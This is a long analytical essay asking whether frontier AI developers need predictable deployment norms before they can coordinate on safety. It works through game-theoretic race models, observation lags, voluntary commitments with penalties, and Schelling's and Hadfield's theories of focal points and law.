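# Do AI developers need predictable deployment norms before they can coordinate on safety?

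## The question and the rival answers

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, staff and investment, and a company that spends longer testing a model risks launching it after a rival's. Executives and researchers at these companies say they would like to coordinate on safety, and in 2026 some of them publicly called for slower development.

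One view is that AI firms cannot plan or cooperate over years unless they can first predict how their rivals will deploy models. A company that holds a model back for three months of testing needs some idea of what its rivals will do in that time. It can hardly have one if every rival decides afresh, launch by launch, how much to test and whom to give access. The opposing view is that predictable rules will follow once firms have a reason to hold back, a way to watch one another, or a regulator that can punish them. The dispute bears on whether to begin by writing release rules or by building the inspections and laws that might produce them.

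### Terms

A developer trains a model, which a deployer then builds into a product or service. A deployment norm is a shared expectation, written or not, about what a developer does before, during and after releasing a model. One company's practice becomes a norm only when others come to expect it. An early candidate is the staged release of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in steps because of safety and security concerns, while sharing it with a few research partners. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes the staged release as an experiment in responsible publication.

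A rule has predictable content when others can tell in advance what it will require. Anthropic is trying out such a rule. After it finishes training a model that raises the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make its successors more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A rival that trusts Anthropic can plan around the 14-day wait.

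Predictable procedure is a weaker property. It means that others can tell in advance who may change a rule, when and on what grounds, even if the rule's content will change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would partly meet this standard. It includes a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend. Developers would know which body decides but not how long a particular wait would last. According to Mynavi News, extensions would be left to the agency's judgement, so the grounds for them would still be hard to foresee.

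Coordination means that rivals adjust their conduct to one another for safety, and some forms demand more than others. In the least demanding form, developers share information. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the example of publishing a safety technique that other companies can then adopt. In a more demanding form, developers use common tests, such as the shared benchmarks that Askell and colleagues suggested. In the most demanding form, they slow down together. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition about slowing down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories thought the world did not yet have the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately.

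Deployment norms can achieve only so much because they cover release, which is only one part of what a developer does. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company trains frontier models, endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Companies could fully comply with a norm against releasing new capabilities and still race to develop them in private.

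### Why firms that prefer care might rush

In most industries, firms have selfish reasons to make safe products because buyers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues argue that these pressures are weaker in AI because customers cannot judge how risky a model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and regulators struggle to learn enough about the technology to write good rules.

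Competition makes this worse. If one company cuts safety work to gain speed, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places worsen, which gives them a reason to cut too. If they all cut, they finish in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it would do better by defecting. Cooperating, in this analysis, means maintaining an acceptable level of safety work while still competing in everything else.

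The argument assumes that being first is a fairly large advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be. Late entrants can free-ride on the leader's research and face less uncertainty about regulation. If those advantages outweigh the benefits of being first, companies have less reason to rush and the problem is smaller.

Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*. Write *a* for its payoff when both are careful, *b* when it alone is careful, *c* when it alone rushes, and *d* when both rush. Care is then the better choice if

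*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Five conditions for cooperation come out of this inequality:

- High trust: the company is more confident that others will cooperate (*p* is high).
- Shared upside: mutual care is worth more (*a* is high).
- Low exposure: being the only careful one costs less (*b* is not too bad).
- Low advantage: exploiting a careful rival gains less (*c* is low).
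- Shared downside: mutual rushing is worse for everyone (*d* is low).

A predictable norm most directly affects trust, because it gives each company grounds for a higher *p*. Its effect on the other four is doubtful, and the industrial examples in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, help to show why. The example for low exposure is a European directive that required electronics makers to use lead-free solder if they wanted to sell in the EU. The closed market protected the firms that complied, because a firm that stuck with lead could not sell there and so could do them little damage. A release norm without such a barrier might still reduce exposure a little, because a lab that roughly knows its rival's launch date can prepare for it.

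USB connectors are an example of low advantage. A manufacturer gains little by departing from the standard, since its plug would not fit most devices. Release rules seem to have no equivalent, because a model that skipped its safety tests may run in customers' software just as well as one that passed them. Shared upside and shared downside depend on how much good careful development does and how much harm failures do, and knowing a rival's release practice changes neither. Results from common tests could convince companies that failures are worse than they had thought, but so could results from a test no one expected.

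### Two labs, two games

In this example, two labs each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows one lab's payoffs; the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| This lab's choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Rush | 3 in the assurance game, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Here, rushing against a careful rival yields 3, less than the 4 from joint care. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, care yields 4*p* on average and rushing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. The two are equal at *p* = 2/3, so care is better above that. A lab that puts the chance at one half will rush (2.5 against 2), even though both labs would rather be careful together. If a believable norm raises its estimate to three quarters, the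 lab will switch to care with the payoffs unchanged.

If rushing against a careful rival instead yields 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by rushing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual care to mutual rushing. Rushing yields 3*p* + 2, which exceeds the 4*p* from being careful for every possible *p*. Even a lab that is certain its rival will be careful gets 5 by rushing and 4 by being careful too. A norm that only provides information can solve the assurance game but not a single round of this one. That limit may not hold when labs deal with each other repeatedly, because they can then reward and punish each other.

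Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem broadly enough to include both the prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game between labs that distrust each other. An older definition, from the political theorist Jon Elster, requires that each party gain by defecting regardless of what the others do, which is true only of the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues instead require that each party gain by defecting "given what we expect others will do". Two people can therefore agree that AI developers face a collective action problem and still reasonably disagree about whether better information would solve it.

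Sources disagree about which game the AI labs are playing. Axios calls their position a "classic prisoner's dilemma". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this reading, arguing that racing to build artificial general intelligence may not be in the parties' interest once they count the risks and the likelihood of provoking their opponent to race as well. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue that the game depends on how dangerous the technology is. In their model, two firms choose between racing (developing at full speed) and pacing (holding capability growth to the speed at which safety work advances). Racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low, and pacing is the only one when risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, and shared expectations could plausibly decide which one the firms end up in.

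### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

The claim that developers need predictable norms has three readings, which differ greatly in strength. Norms are necessary if coordination never happens without them, so one clear counterexample would refute this reading. They are sufficient if they produce coordination on their own. They are helpful if they make coordination more likely or more durable, which is much easier to believe but less interesting to establish.

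In the assurance game, a believed norm is sufficient for the two labs to coordinate on safety, but it is not necessary, because a long record of careful launches or a trusted inspector could raise *p* just as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the norm alone has no effect. A fine of 1.5 points for rushing would reduce the payoff from rushing to 3.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a rushing one. This turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which care is best once *p* reaches one half. Labs that distrust each other would still rush despite the fine, and even labs that trust each other would rush without it. The norm and the fine both help here, but a study that looked at either in isolation might wrongly conclude that it was useless.

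The answer may also depend on the level of coordination. Companies might share information without settled release rules but need those rules to slow down together.

### Five answers

The norms-first answer is that companies cannot honour their commitments to one another until they know what those commitments require. Askell and colleagues come near this position when they write that accurate information about existing beliefs lets parties "stabilize their expectations", and when they warn that an unclear agreement may leave no clear line between honouring it and breaking it. But they present better information as one of four strategies, never as a precondition. Torges gives a further reason in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*: agreements in coordination games largely enforce themselves, because whoever breaks them is hurt too. His subject is compatibility between AI systems,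 so the point applies to release rules only if the companies are in something like the assurance game. He also allows that norms can emerge by trial and error, which weakens the claim that they must come first. Evidence against the norms-first answer would be rivals that sustained demanding coordination while their release rules were still changing, and settled on a common rule afterwards.

The incentives-first answer is that companies will be careful if care pays, and the rules will then describe what they already do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, holds that technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation matters because it changes what the market rewards. Amodei relies on a gentler pressure, asking recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those employers then become much more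 interested in the practice, but this is his account of his own company, and he reports interest, not adoption. This answer would be weakened if labs kept rushing even though being careful together already paid best, and stopped only when a shared rule gave them reason to trust each other.

Another answer is that developers first need to be able to observe each other's work, because a promise that nobody can check should do little to change a rival's expectations. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when there is an observation lag, the delay before rivals can see a developer's internal progress, because a firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats embedded evaluators as the key step in making any commitment to pace verifiable. These are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's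 systems and practices. Long-lasting restraint between rivals who could not see into each other's work would be evidence that observation is unnecessary. If rivals saw everything and still raced, that would show observation is not sufficient.

The enforcement-first answer is that voluntary rules bind only willing companies, and one unwilling company may be enough to restart the race. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes and attacks Amodei's argument that regulation is the most effective way to pace AI development because it reaches firms that would not cooperate. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that by November he was warning that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself. The American Conservative objects that costly rules would shelter incumbents from newcomers. This is a serious point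 about who gains from enforcement, but it leaves open whether enforcement works. Those who favour enforcement need some predictability too, since a fine deters only companies that expect to pay it, but they deny that companies must first be able to predict each other. It would be evidence against their view if a voluntary scheme without sanctions held when breaking it would have been profitable.

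*Revisable rules.* On this view, any rule fixed today will fit future models badly. Askell and colleagues say that nobody can fully prescribe strategies for cooperation in advance, because the information needed for later decisions does not exist yet. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that AI moves far faster than political institutions. Supporters of this view can let the requirements change, provided that the procedure is predictable and everyone knows who may change them and how. They would have to reconsider if fixed rules stayed useful through several generations of models, or if companies used revision mainly to loosen their obligations and rivals stopped believing the rules as a result.

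## Formal models of rival developers

### Repeated rounds

If the two labs play the prisoner's dilemma described above only once, each scores higher by rushing, whatever the other does. If they instead face each other again at every model launch, each could follow a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger: be careful until the other lab rushes, then rush forever. The first lab to rush then gets 5 points instead of 4 in that round, but 2 instead of 4 in every later round.

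Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the lab cares about later rounds. Let *δ* be the weight it puts on the next round relative to the current one. The weight is low if the lab is impatient, or if it doubts that there will be a next round. Permanent care is worth 4/(1 − *δ*), and rushing now is worth 5 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Care is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3.

A lab that values the next launch at least a third as much as this one will therefore stay careful without a regulator or fine, provided that it expects its rival to follow the same rule and to notice any rushing quickly. If a lab can rush for *m* rounds before its rival reacts, the condition becomes *δ*ᵐ ≥ 1/3, where *δ* is the weight it gives the next launch relative to this one. *δ* must then be at least about 0.58 for two rounds and 0.76 for four.

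An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, and this game has many. Rushing in every round is always an equilibrium, because a lab that is careful against a rival that will rush regardless gets 0 instead of 2. A lax rule, such as properly testing every second launch, is also an equilibrium once *δ* reaches 0.58. Permanent rushing is a severe enough punishment to sustain many patterns, including mediocre ones. The folk theorem generalises this result. If players are patient enough, almost any pattern that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium.

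More patience does not help the labs choose among these patterns. At *δ* = 0.6, for instance, "test every launch" and "test every second launch" are both stable. If one lab assumes the strict rule and the other assumes the lax one, the strict lab sees the first untested launch as a betrayal and responds by rushing forever. Cooperation fails because the labs have not settled what counts as a breach, even though both have enough incentive to cooperate and can see everything the other does. This is the strongest support that repeated games offer for the norms-first answer. However, the labs only need to know the rule, and they might learn it as well from a few rounds of experience as from a written agreement.

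*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that AI development fails to meet strong assumptions behind the folk theorem: patient players, infinite repetition and perfectly observable actions. The worry about repetition seems to merit attention, because if one launch could settle the race for good, the weight on the next round may be far below a third. But cooperation can survive without perfect observation, as the calculation with hidden rounds shows, so the length of the delay before actions are observed matters more than whether observation is perfect.

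### A race with a shared disaster

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh replace the rounds with continuous time and add a danger that both firms share. Each firm picks a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which it can change at any moment. Its capability is the running total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and its chance per unit of time is called the hazard.

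Firms run that risk because capability earns money. If a firm has capability *A* and its rival has *B*, the firm earns profit at the rate exp(*αA* − *βB*). Its own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate *β*. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*, and development costs nothing. The hazard may rise as the firms move further past the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a race starting from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does.

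Two cutoffs for the effective hazard separate the three outcomes described earlier:

- **Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing is an equilibrium.** This cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. When the hazard is lower than that, the firms prefer joint racing to joint pacing.
- **Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing stops being an equilibrium and pacing remains one.** This cutoff is the extra growth that a single firm gets by racing when its rival's path stays the same. When the hazard is higher, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down even if its rival always races.
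- **Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria.**

The middle region has width (1 − *g*)*β*. It is wide when a rival's progress greatly reduces a firm's profits and would disappear if firms did not compete for the same money.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. As a multiple of a firm's initial rate of profit, joint pacing from a tie is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 0.400 and joint racing is worth 1/(2 + the effective hazard). They also consider a leader that starts on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival, and slows to the threshold's speed until the rival catches up. The table compares the leader's options at three hazards. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the result of slowing alone at a hazard of 0.9, and the other entries follow from their formulas.

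| Effective hazard | Both pace from a tie | Leader races | Leader slows, and both pace once level | Leader slows, but both race once level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.389 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.322 |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing together than racing together. But if the leader expects its rival to keep racing, it gets 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races. If it expects the rival to start pacing after catching up, it gets 0.370 from slowing down, so it slows down. The leader's choice changes only because its expectation does, since the technology, profits and discount rate are the same in both cases.

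At 0.3, the leader races regardless of how it expects the rival to behave, because the payoff from racing, 0.435, is higher than both payoffs from slowing down. At 1.2, it slows down regardless, because even the lower of those two payoffs, 0.322, is higher than the 0.313 it would get from racing.

Fudenberg and Koh's model contains no norms, so any conclusion about them has to be inferred from the role of shared expectations. These can determine whether the firms race or pace only in the middle region of danger. At lower levels of danger, either firm can secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so trust cannot sustain permanent joint pacing. At higher levels, a leader has reason to slow down even if it expects the worst of its rival. Incentives determine which region the firms are in, so the norms-first and incentives-first answers could each be right at a different level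 of danger.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing, and can move firms between regions. But faster safety progress does not always get rid of racing. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and rises slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even as *g* approaches the maximum development speed.

Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, firms that begin far above the threshold still race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean losing too much growth and staying exposed to disaster. An agreement that comes late could therefore fail even between firms that fully trust each other.

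The grim trigger also works in this setting. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, the threat of permanent racing sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. No further condition like the 1/3 in the repeated game is needed, because each firm instantly sees when its rival departs from pacing, so the rival has no time to profit.

### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh then add an observation lag, *L*. A firm's new capability becomes visible to its rival, and begins to affect profits and risk, only after *L* units of time. A firm that secretly races therefore gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). It keeps this lead because the rival can match its speed but not exceed it.

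The tolerable lag depends on the hazard. With the same parameters and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing is worth 0.400. Secretly racing is worth 0.382 if the lag is 0.3, so firms have no reason to cheat, but 0.410 if the lag is 1. The break-even lag is about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6 it is only about 0.09, because racing is less dangerous and cheating is therefore more attractive. Firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, but they can at every lag if it is above the upper cutoff of 1. The parameters are illustrative, so these lags do not translate into months.

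Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. If two firms start level and one is certain to race, the other would lose money by slowing down without reducing the danger, because the hazard depends on whichever firm is ahead. This holds even above the upper cutoff, which complicates the inference about the middle region. The lag result uses Nash equilibrium, a looser test of stability. It requires that no firm gain by leaving the expected path, but not that firms behave sensibly in every situation off that path. By this test, expectations could matter at high hazards too.

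Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, such as METR, which assesses frontier models, could shorten the lag before information reaches rivals. The evaluator would have to report to those rivals, because reporting only to the host developer would not shorten the lag. Prompt reports could make pacing possible where secrecy had prevented it, but would not ensure that firms chose it, because racing would still be an equilibrium.

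The lag in this model is also fixed, and both firms know its length, so a newly released model reveals exactly how far the rival had got *L* units of time earlier. Suppose instead that a developer released one model after two months of internal use and the next after ten. A strong release could then result from steady pacing over ten months or a secret sprint over two, and its rival could not easily tell which. Stable release timing might therefore partly substitute for inspection. This is a further inference, as Fudenberg and Koh do not study a lag that developers can vary, but it suggests that predictable deployment could be useful even if developers must first be able to observe each other's progress.

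### When information adds to the danger

Better information about rivals can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each choose once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

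For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, the model gives a 25% risk of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 50% if each team knows only its own capability and 52% if all capabilities are public. With public information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety heavily to stay in front. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but public information is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With *e* and *μ* both at 0.5, the risk is 50% under ignorance, 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public information.

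In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. They find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, and more when they learn they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

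These models are compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's because the players learn different things. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how capable their rivals are, but they move only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's choice of safety level. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other's conduct over time and can respond to it. An embedded evaluator might reveal both conduct and capability. A report that a lab had completed an agreed test could reassure rivals without revealing how close the race was, provided it left out the score. Conduct and capability are harder to separate when labs have agreed to pace their development, because each lab then needs to know how fast its rivals' capabilities are growing.

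### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop permanently. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, and both know that they are both rational, then in any equilibrium neither advances past the point at which a firm would choose to stop if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

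If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can again be an equilibrium. In one numerical example, this happens when learning of a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average. When firms learn sooner, every equilibrium in the example ends with both stopping, although each would prefer the other to stop first and they may overshoot the limit while they wait.

This is more encouraging than the lag result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where racing persisted however short the lag was. Part of the reason may be that stopping is permanent in this model, so once a firm has stopped, its rival can predict its conduct perfectly without any shared rule. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the limit no longer applies if firms can resume development. Threats to restart could then sustain a race beyond the limit, though they could also support an earlier stop. An ordinary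 pause by an AI company is much easier to reverse than a stop in this model.

In the next version of the model, each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or a type that never stops, whatever happens. The race can now end in two ways. One firm can stop first, hoping that its rival is rational and will follow, or both can stop together on a date known in advance. If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first is safer, because a rational rival follows sooner. But the joint date becomes less reliable, because each firm is tempted to keep going past it and stop only after confirming that the other has stopped.

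In Fudenberg and Koh's example, suppose that each firm gives the other an 8% chance of being rational. This can be enough because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. The effect of faster news is then uneven:

- If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, stopping together is an equilibrium, and so is racing to disaster.
- If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
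- If it takes less than about 0.56 units, going first becomes worthwhile, and rational firms may stop. Even with instant news, however, the formula only guarantees that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is below about 30%.

A developer that improved monitoring a little could therefore end up worse off than one that left it alone or improved it a lot. In the example, a predictable rule, even one as simple as a known stopping date, would matter most at intermediate levels of trust, when stopping and racing are both equilibria and neither firm will go first. Firms ignore the date when trust is too low, and they don't need to agree on one when trust is high and news travels fast, because one firm can stop and let the other follow.

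### Promises with penalties

None of the models so far include promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds them to a race between pairs of teams. In each round, a safe team gives up some payoff and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team gives up nothing and moves faster. The first team to reach the target wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner may lose everything in a disaster. Han and colleagues calculate how behaviour spreads in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well, rather than what perfectly rational teams would do.

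When unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the result depends on the risk of disaster. Below about 33%, unsafe development is better for the players as a group, because they collect prizes 1.5 times as fast and keep more than two-thirds of them. Above about 78%, players settle on safety without help. Between those levels, they would do better if everyone were safe, but copying each other leads them towards unsafe development.

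Before a race, two teams may promise each other to be safe, and the promise takes effect only if both agree. If a team breaks the promise, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Teams that refuse to promise face no penalty. But the most successful teams in the lower part of the dilemma zone promise, punish cheats, and develop unsafely against anyone who refuses, so refusing does not let a team exploit a careful rival.

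Compared with punishment alone, this system reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone and also performs better when the risk is low. In the earlier model in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), teams could punish any unsafe rival. When punishment slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it discouraged risks that the teams would have been better off taking. With voluntary promises, teams can openly decline to promise safety and take those risks. The system works less well when punishing a team that breaks its promise slows both teams equally, because some teams then promise safety and break their word.

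This is evidence that incentives and enforcement can produce safe conduct without an existing norm. No team starts out expecting others to promise, and promising spreads because it benefits the teams that do it. But the teams know exactly what they are promising. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later summary of this research, acknowledges that the models allow only safe or unsafe development. A partner can also tell whether a team kept its promise. The teams therefore need to know what a promise requires before they can punish anyone for breaking it, but they do not need to predict that their rivals will make one.

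### Two firms, a known threshold and no outsiders

Most of these results concern two players, while several companies train frontier models. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk under ignorance from 25% to 70%, and under public information from 52% to 75%. But a larger field can be safer if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team that takes big risks is then less likely to win.

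*Racing to Ruin* suggests that having many rivals need not keep firms from stopping at the limit, at least when everyone is rational and sees everything. A firm that stops knows that the others will see it, each of them knows the same about those who remain, and so on down to a last firm that prefers to stop on its own. This reasoning quickly weakens when firms doubt each other. If a firm is 90% sure that each of five rivals will stop, and the probabilities are independent, it is only 59% sure that all five will.

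The players are also usually alike at the start, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a leading state and a laggard. It finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it catches up. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange for the laggard's promise to stay out of one kind of technology. The pact can enforce itself because each side keeps gaining from it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only when the gap between the rivals falls within certain ranges. These are models of states, but they suggest that unequal developers might keep a bargain without first adopting the same release rule.

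The assumption that firms know the safety threshold is a bigger problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms know where the threshold is, how fast it is rising and how the hazard grows above it. Real developers could disagree about all of these. If one believes that the effective hazard is 0.3 and another believes that it is 1.2, the first will race no matter what it learns about its rival's plans. Developers also need a common threshold to tell whether a rival is pacing. Han and colleagues note that the risks of a new technology may remain unclear until it is widely adopted, when it is already difficult to control. The formal models assume that developers agree on how to measure danger, but real developers may need to reach that agreement before they can agree on how fast to go.

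The kind of danger matters as well as its size. *Racing to Ruin* mostly concerns a risk that ends when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a risk that persists after every firm has stopped, and find that it restrains firms only if it grows with further development. A severe but constant risk gives firms no reason to stop, because they face it either way. Raising the risk by the same amount at every level of capability even prolongs the race, because firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have less to protect.

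Finally, these models mostly leave out harm to the public and competition from newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit for the two firms, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to society. Han and colleagues also count only the racers' payoffs when they conclude that unsafe development is collectively better at low risk, so that conclusion could reverse if a disaster also hurt the public. If two firms pace at speed *g* with a lead of *G* over a newcomer that races, they will lose that lead in *G*/(1 − *g*) units of time. At *g* = 1/2, a lead of 1 lasts 2 units, however well the two firms can predict each other.

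## Theories of norms, law and contracts

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Even if both labs in the repeated game are patient, they still need a way to choose between testing every launch and testing every second one. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people often solve problems like this without talking. For *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station at noon. An option that each person picks because they expect the others to pick it is called a focal point.

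All-or-nothing rules make better focal points than rules of degree. Schelling pointed out that enemies can settle on using no poison gas without negotiating, whereas a limit on gas raises questions about how much, where and when. By the same reasoning, labs should find it easier to settle on testing every model than every second one, and on a full stop than a somewhat slower pace. Pacing should therefore be harder to coordinate on, because it is a matter of degree. Schelling's work also poses a problem for the norms-first answer, because his subjects had no norm about where to meet and only had to find the same place obvious.

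A focal point is enough when everyone wants to make the same choice, but punishing a breach usually requires some sacrifice from the punisher. In *What is Law?* (2012), Gillian Hadfield (a co-author of Askell's paper on cooperation) and Barry Weingast model this harder case. One seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, who pay in advance. Now and then the seller can save money by giving one of them something worthless. No state or court can punish the seller, and only a boycott by both buyers would deter cheating. Boycotting also leaves a buyer worse off, because each would rather keep buying and sometimes be cheated than not buy at all.

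Hadfield and Weingast model a seller and two buyers, each with its own view of what counts as cheating, which nobody else can work out. Neither buyer can therefore tell when the other has a fair complaint, and the seller cannot tell which conduct to avoid. Their solution is an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not and has no other power. If both buyers boycott the seller whenever the institution finds a wrong, the seller has reason to behave. Each buyer has reason to join the boycott even when only the other was wronged, because not joining would reveal that it no longer supports the scheme, and deterrence would collapse.

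Buyers will support this institution even if they often disagree with it. Suppose that a good costs 7 and is worth 10, and the seller gets a chance to cheat a given buyer in 20% of periods. If nothing deters the seller, the buyer makes 0.8 × 10 − 7 = 1 per period on average, so a one-period boycott costs it 1. If the institution condemns a share *s* of what this buyer considers cheating, deterrence adds 2*s* to each later period. If the buyer values each period half as much as the one before, all later periods together are worth as much to it as the current one. The boycott is then worthwhile if 2*s* is at least 1, so the institution has to condemn only half of what the buyer considers cheating. The share must be higher if the buyer doubts that the other buyer will join in.

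Hadfield and Weingast use this model to explain several features that people associate with law. Rulings must be general and stable enough for buyers to predict future rulings from past ones. They must apply to future conduct and follow the announced rules. One recognised body must settle doubtful cases, or the buyers will boycott at different times. That body should be neutral, and it should hear arguments in public, because only the parties know their own circumstances. The rules must also benefit everyone whose help the boycott needs, but they need not benefit anyone else. A release standard might similarly serve the companies that uphold it but not the public.

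The legal philosopher Lon Fuller had given a similar list in *The Morality of Law* (1964): rules must be public, clear, prospective, reasonably constant, general, consistent, possible to obey and applied as announced. If a testing standard changes in June and covers models released in March, a developer could not have complied with it in March. Fuller asks only for reasonable constancy, so standards can still be revised. Other philosophers, such as Joseph Raz, think most of these features make a legal system better but are not required for one to exist. Predictable deployment norms might likewise help developers coordinate on safety without being necessary.

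Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an order can exist, but they do not model how it arises. They show that clear and unique rulings are sufficient, but leave open how much ambiguity the buyers could tolerate. The punishers in their model are customers, so the closest counterpart in AI would be large deployers that refuse to buy from a developer that skipped an agreed test. Rival labs that punish each other by rushing also need a common definition of a breach, but they may be tempted to find breaches where there are none, because rushing benefits them.

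### Investing in a rule that may not last

Predictability also matters when a lab plans its own spending. Suppose labs have adopted a testing rule, and one of them can spend 10 on a testing facility that others would share. The facility will be worth 16 to that lab if the rule lasts and 2 if the labs drop it. The lab thinks the rule has a 70% chance of lasting.

Investing now yields 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 2 − 10 = 1.8 on average. If the lab waits to see whether the rule lasts, it can invest only when it does, which yields 0.7 × (16 − 10) = 4.2 before any loss from delay. Waiting is better by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, because there is a 30% chance that the labs drop the rule, and a lab that had already invested would then lose 8. Unless delay loses it more than 2.4, the lab will wait, even though investing now has a positive expected return. If it thought the rule had a 90% chance of lasting, waiting would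 be better by only 0.8.

If several labs put off building test facilities because they fear a testing rule will lapse, the rule becomes more likely to lapse. A credible commitment to the rule could prompt them to invest, which would help the rule last. This gives the norms-first answer a mechanism that doesn't require labs to trust their rivals' intentions.

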